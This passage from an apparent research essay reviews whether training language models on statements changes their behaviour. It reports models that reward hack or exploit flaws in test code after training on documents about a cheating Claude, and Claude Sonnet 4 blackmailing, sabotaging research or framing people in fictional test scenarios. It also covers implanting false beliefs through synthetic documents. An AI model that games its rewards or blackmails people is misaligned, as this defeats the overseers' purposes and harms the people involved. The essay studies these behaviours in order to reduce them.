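| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Rarely |
| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Rarely |

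The successes with the latest events are less impressive than they look because the real events were often surprising, so the model tended to assign a higher probability to the false versions even before the training. The stricter probe may have detected that the model still represented a claim as false, or only that the claim fitted badly with everything else the model had learned.

The model trained on the claim about gravity showed an unusual disconnect. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A user who asked only for that critique would have expected the model to use the correct law in calculations.

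Researchers have since tried to produce the same depth of belief with a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents, each paired with a tagged list of the facts it assumed, so that the model would learn to treat anything in the list as true. This worked better than simply asserting a fact in the prompt, but the model still abandoned the fact when a user argued with it over several turns.

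Training on statements also seems to have less effect on topics further from those in the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political leanings shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the training still affected their behaviour in a test of gender bias.

### Documents about cheating

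Statements about baking temperatures are a poor test of whether training changes how a model behaves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary 2025 report from Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested training on statements about how a model behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as o3 did when it copied the scoring program's answer.

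The researchers generated two large sets of documents. One described a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The largest model hacked its rewards 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second set instead. For a Haiku model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%, respectively.

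Both sets of documents used words such as "reward" about equally often, so exposure to the topic can't explain why they moved behaviour in opposite directions. The content of the statements made the difference, which is the counterfactual dependence that Broersen asks for. But the documents about a cheating Claude did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why.

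The criteria for cheating were also loose. In one task, a model had to write an evocative description of an artwork using as many art terms as possible, and pretentious writing could count as reward hacking. Blatant cheating was much rarer. When Haiku models could see a flaw in the code that tested their programs, the model trained on the first set of documents tried to exploit it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

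More realistic post-training removed the increase in this kind of cheating and left only slight increases in the milder kinds. But when the researchers later put models in a setting that rewarded cheating, those trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about rewards much more than the others. The documents could apparently affect what a model learned later even after their effect on its behaviour had mostly faded.

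### From behaviour to statements

Broersen wants the connection to work in both directions, so that an agent can also report on its own abilities and actions. He holds that a chatbot cannot do this by introspection or by observing itself, and that its statements about itself come from what its developers taught it to say.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell me about yourself*. They trained models to choose the riskier of two options in questions about money, using data that never described this habit. When asked, the models described themselves as bold or fond of risk. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure.

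Broersen's proposed common cause cannot easily explain these results, because nobody had written a text describing the new habit. The connection must have formed inside the model, but it need not be introspection. Training on risky choices could have made the model play a generally reckless character, who would both gamble and talk like a gambler. Blandfort and Pawar found that models forecast their own misconduct poorly, which also suggests that such self-knowledge is limited. A model may be able to name a strong habit it has just acquired but be unable to predict where it will cheat.

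### Through the reasoning text

When a model writes a rule in its reasoning text, the rule becomes part of the input it uses to choose an action, so the model doesn't have to rely on its parameters alone to connect the statement with the action.

In 2024, OpenAI developed a training method called deliberative alignment. The developers gave a model written safety rules and had it reason about which rules applied to a request before answering. They then trained the model on the reasoning and the answers, but left the rules out of the prompt so that it had to recall them. A further stage rewarded answers that followed the rules. This method avoids Broersen's objection to training on human feedback, because the model learns to write the reasons as well as the answers. However, reasoning text can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

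Okcu and colleagues measured whether reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its beliefs. In the grid with the key and the door, they used probes to estimate where gpt-oss-20b took itself to be, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is then

(expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move it made),

where both values are averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. When the model had to move at once, the gap averaged 0.467. After reasoning it was 0.268.

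Part of this drop may come from the method. The probes identified the right position 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% afterwards, so the estimated belief was spread over more positions. This makes the expected values of the four moves similar, which shrinks the gap whichever move the model makes. A broader measure, which compares each move with the best one for every possible position, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The beliefs also came from probes, not from anything the model said.

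In another part of the study, the researchers did use the model's own reports, asking it at many points in its reasoning about its surroundings and which move it would make. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but a report became correct or incorrect in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from one of the best moves to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all its reports were still correct.

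Inserting a sentence into the reasoning text easily redirected the model, and worked much better than changing its internal states. Pushing its activations towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a push in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases. The researchers may have edited the wrong activations, since the text can affect the move only through the model's internal states.

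### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

If reasons in the text can guide a model, training it to give good reasons might improve its conduct more than training it on good conduct alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average.

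Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. Training on responses in which the assistant also explained the ethical reasons for its choice lowered it to about 3%. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, so the explanations seem to have made most of the difference. The explanations were written for the user, because the model's separate reasoning text was switched off in the training data.

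Training a model to give good ethical advice also improved its own behaviour. In the training conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only said what it thought the user should do. This training reduced the model's own misconduct to about 1%, using 3 million tokens instead of the 85 million that the earlier approach needed for the same result. In the tests, the model acted alone with tools and nobody asked it for advice. The improvement was in ethics, where Broersen expects the disconnect to be most visible.

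The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting could have changed more than the reasons, such as how carefully the options were considered in each response.

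Kutasov and colleagues also trained models to predict documents about the constitution along with stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Because the stories show good conduct as well as describing it, this is weaker evidence that training on statements alone changes behaviour. However, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think themselves, so a model could report some of Claude's values without sharing them.

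Anthropic has also tested whether such documents affect what a model learns from later examples. In a method it calls model spec midtraining, developers train a model on documents about its intended values before training it on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

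### Judging correctly and acting otherwise

These successes don't mean that models generally act on what they can state. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks, with tools such as search engines and databases. In one run, a model had to say which tools a task required. In another, it did the task with free use of the tools. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often a model that named the right tools for a task also used them.

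| Model | Tasks that require tools | Tasks that require none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning text | 55% | 78% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning text | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning text | 89% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning text | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 33% |

Reasoning text helped the models to use tools they had judged necessary. The low figures in the last column do not necessarily show failures to act on knowledge, since someone can say she doesn't need a calculator and then use one to check her answer without contradicting herself. (The 78% for Qwen is also based on few tasks, because Qwen rarely recognised that no tool was necessary without reasoning text.) In tasks that required tools for only some of the steps, GPT-5.5 used exactly the right ones just 15% of the time but completed 85% of the tasks. The study is therefore better evidence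 of wasteful tool use than of models acting against what they know.

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, found a clearer gap between recognising that a question is flawed and saying so when answering it. In one question, a stack of cards contains 543 clubs, and a player who holds 561 of them returns 111. GPT-4 calculated that 93 clubs were left. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 pointed out that the player couldn't hold more clubs than there were. On 1,000 flawed questions, an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters recognised the flaw 95.0% of the time when asked about it, but mentioned it only 10.8% of the time when just answering the question. The 95.0% may overstate the model's ability to spot flaws, since every question was flawed and a model that always reported a flaw would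 have scored 100%.

The researchers then trained the Qwen model on its own answers and judgements of the questions. Each response began with a marker for answering or checking, so the model learned to choose between the two before writing anything else. Afterwards it recognised 67.8% of the flaws without a hint. The training added no judgements from people or a stronger model, so it must have worked largely by getting the model to use an ability it already had.

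### What remains of the disconnect

Broersen's first claim, that stated knowledge is never the basis of behaviour, is false if "never" covers statements in the training data or the reasoning text. Statements in either place can change what a model does, and opposite statements can change it in opposite directions. His reason for the claim also fails, because the models in several of these experiments learned from the documents by token prediction alone, and this did not prevent statements about baking from being turned into code for an oven, whatever the mechanism.

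He could still reply that the documents are a new common cause. They taught the model both to say that cakes bake at 450°F and to set ovens to that temperature, and what it says may have no effect on how it sets them. Meinke and Evans also leave open whether a model retrieves a statement when it acts, or worked out the consequences during training and stored them separately. The model that used an inverse cube law and also rejected it fits separate storage better. Editing the stored claim after training and checking whether the model's answers and actions change together would help decide between the two.

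Training repeatedly brought models' behaviour closer to what they had read or the judgements they could make, so the second claim, that more training cannot remove the disconnect between what a model says and does, is too strong. But none of these methods guarantees a connection. The effects were sometimes tiny, sometimes faded after further training and sometimes did not appear in one of several models. A developer could not have predicted these outcomes from the model's statements.

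The results for ethics are evidence against the idea that moral knowledge is especially disconnected from behaviour. They do not refute the third claim, because nobody has trained a model on statements about grammar, chess and ethics in the same way and compared how much its behaviour changes in each area.
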